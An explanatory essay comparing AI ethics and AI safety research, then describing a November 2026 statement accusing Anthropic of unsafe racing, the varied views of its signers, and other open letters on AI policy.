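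Research on AI ethics and research on AI safety had seven kinds of risk in common, including AI systems that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, poor information about training data, weak governance and deliberate misuse. The two fields often had different reasons for studying them. Ethics researchers wanted explanations so that a person harmed by a decision could challenge it, while safety researchers wanted them so that engineers could prevent failures. When they studied misleading benchmarks, ethics researchers looked for unfair results and safety researchers looked for missed dangers.

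The two fields differed more in their methods. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects, but safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers monitored the reasoning some models write out before they answer, a method absent from the ethics papers. A mathematical comparison of the abstracts suggested that the fields were growing more alike, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of this similarity may come from AI writing tools, which make everybody's prose more alike.

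The study is good evidence that the two fields work on many of the same problems, but much weaker evidence that they could agree on what to do. For instance, two researchers can both study downloadable models while one wants more of them, so that outsiders can inspect AI, and the other wants fewer, so that criminals can't misuse it. Researchers seldom say in an abstract what they would ban or fund, and a single reader sorted all 3,550 abstracts. The study also deliberately left out the influence of funding and disagreements that may be impossible to resolve.

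### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and that the company advertises its concern for safety while weakening its promises. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to gain power. More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to the center's *AISN #86*.

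The signers expect very different things from AI. Nate Soares thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. Gary Marcus thinks the industry exaggerates what its machines can do. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading "accelerationist", meaning he wants AI to develop as fast as possible.

Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* sets out the specific charges. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also accuses it of trying to weaken proposed laws in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation. In its filing for investors, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The physicist Max Tegmark, another signer, said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners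 say* (2026) that the company warned the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to investors. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

The dropped promise is documented, and anyone can compare the company's warnings with its share prospectus. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic is unsafe, because the statement criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out.

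The statement's wording helps explain how such different people could sign it. It attributes the warning about losing control of AI to Anthropic, so signers don't have to believe the warning themselves. Marcus can object that the company uses frightening forecasts to sell its products, and Soares can object that it ignores true forecasts. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes a similar overlap. People who expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution, but no more, don't want a few companies in one country to control it. People who expect superintelligence within three years can't understand why anyone who shares that expectation would keep building it. Both have reason to oppose a small group racing ahead of everyone else.

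People with similar forecasts also disagree about the statement. In Buterin's account, Alexander wants to keep open the option of the more careful companies going as fast as they can, so that they gain a lead over reckless rivals and can use it to work on safety. Alexander and Soares both fear superintelligence and favour a worldwide halt, but they disagree about what a frightened researcher at Anthropic should do if no halt happens.

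Beyond what its text says, the coalition seems to agree that a company shouldn't claim to be safe without showing it, and that no single company should hold so much power. Independent audits would help test safety claims, though an accelerationist might accept only voluntary ones. The coalition has no shared plan for preventing one company from holding too much power. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, describes a treaty proposed by Soares's institute that would put AI chips in registered facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. Verdon's movement exists largely to oppose such controls.

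Signers of other open letters have asked for more. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research. They requested something a government could fund, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, thinks this distinction let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act.

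The same month, a group of economists declared that "we must act now" on AI without naming any policy. In Noahpinion's *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*, the blogger Noah Smith explained that he refused because the organisers might later publish specific proposals, and the public would assume he supported them. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed only after the organisers revised the text. It now calls for steering AI towards complementing human workers, which Smith thinks is impossible.

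People who signed the statement on Anthropic face the same difficulty. If Anthropic left the AI race, Soares would want its rivals to stop too, while Verdon would presumably want them to speed up.
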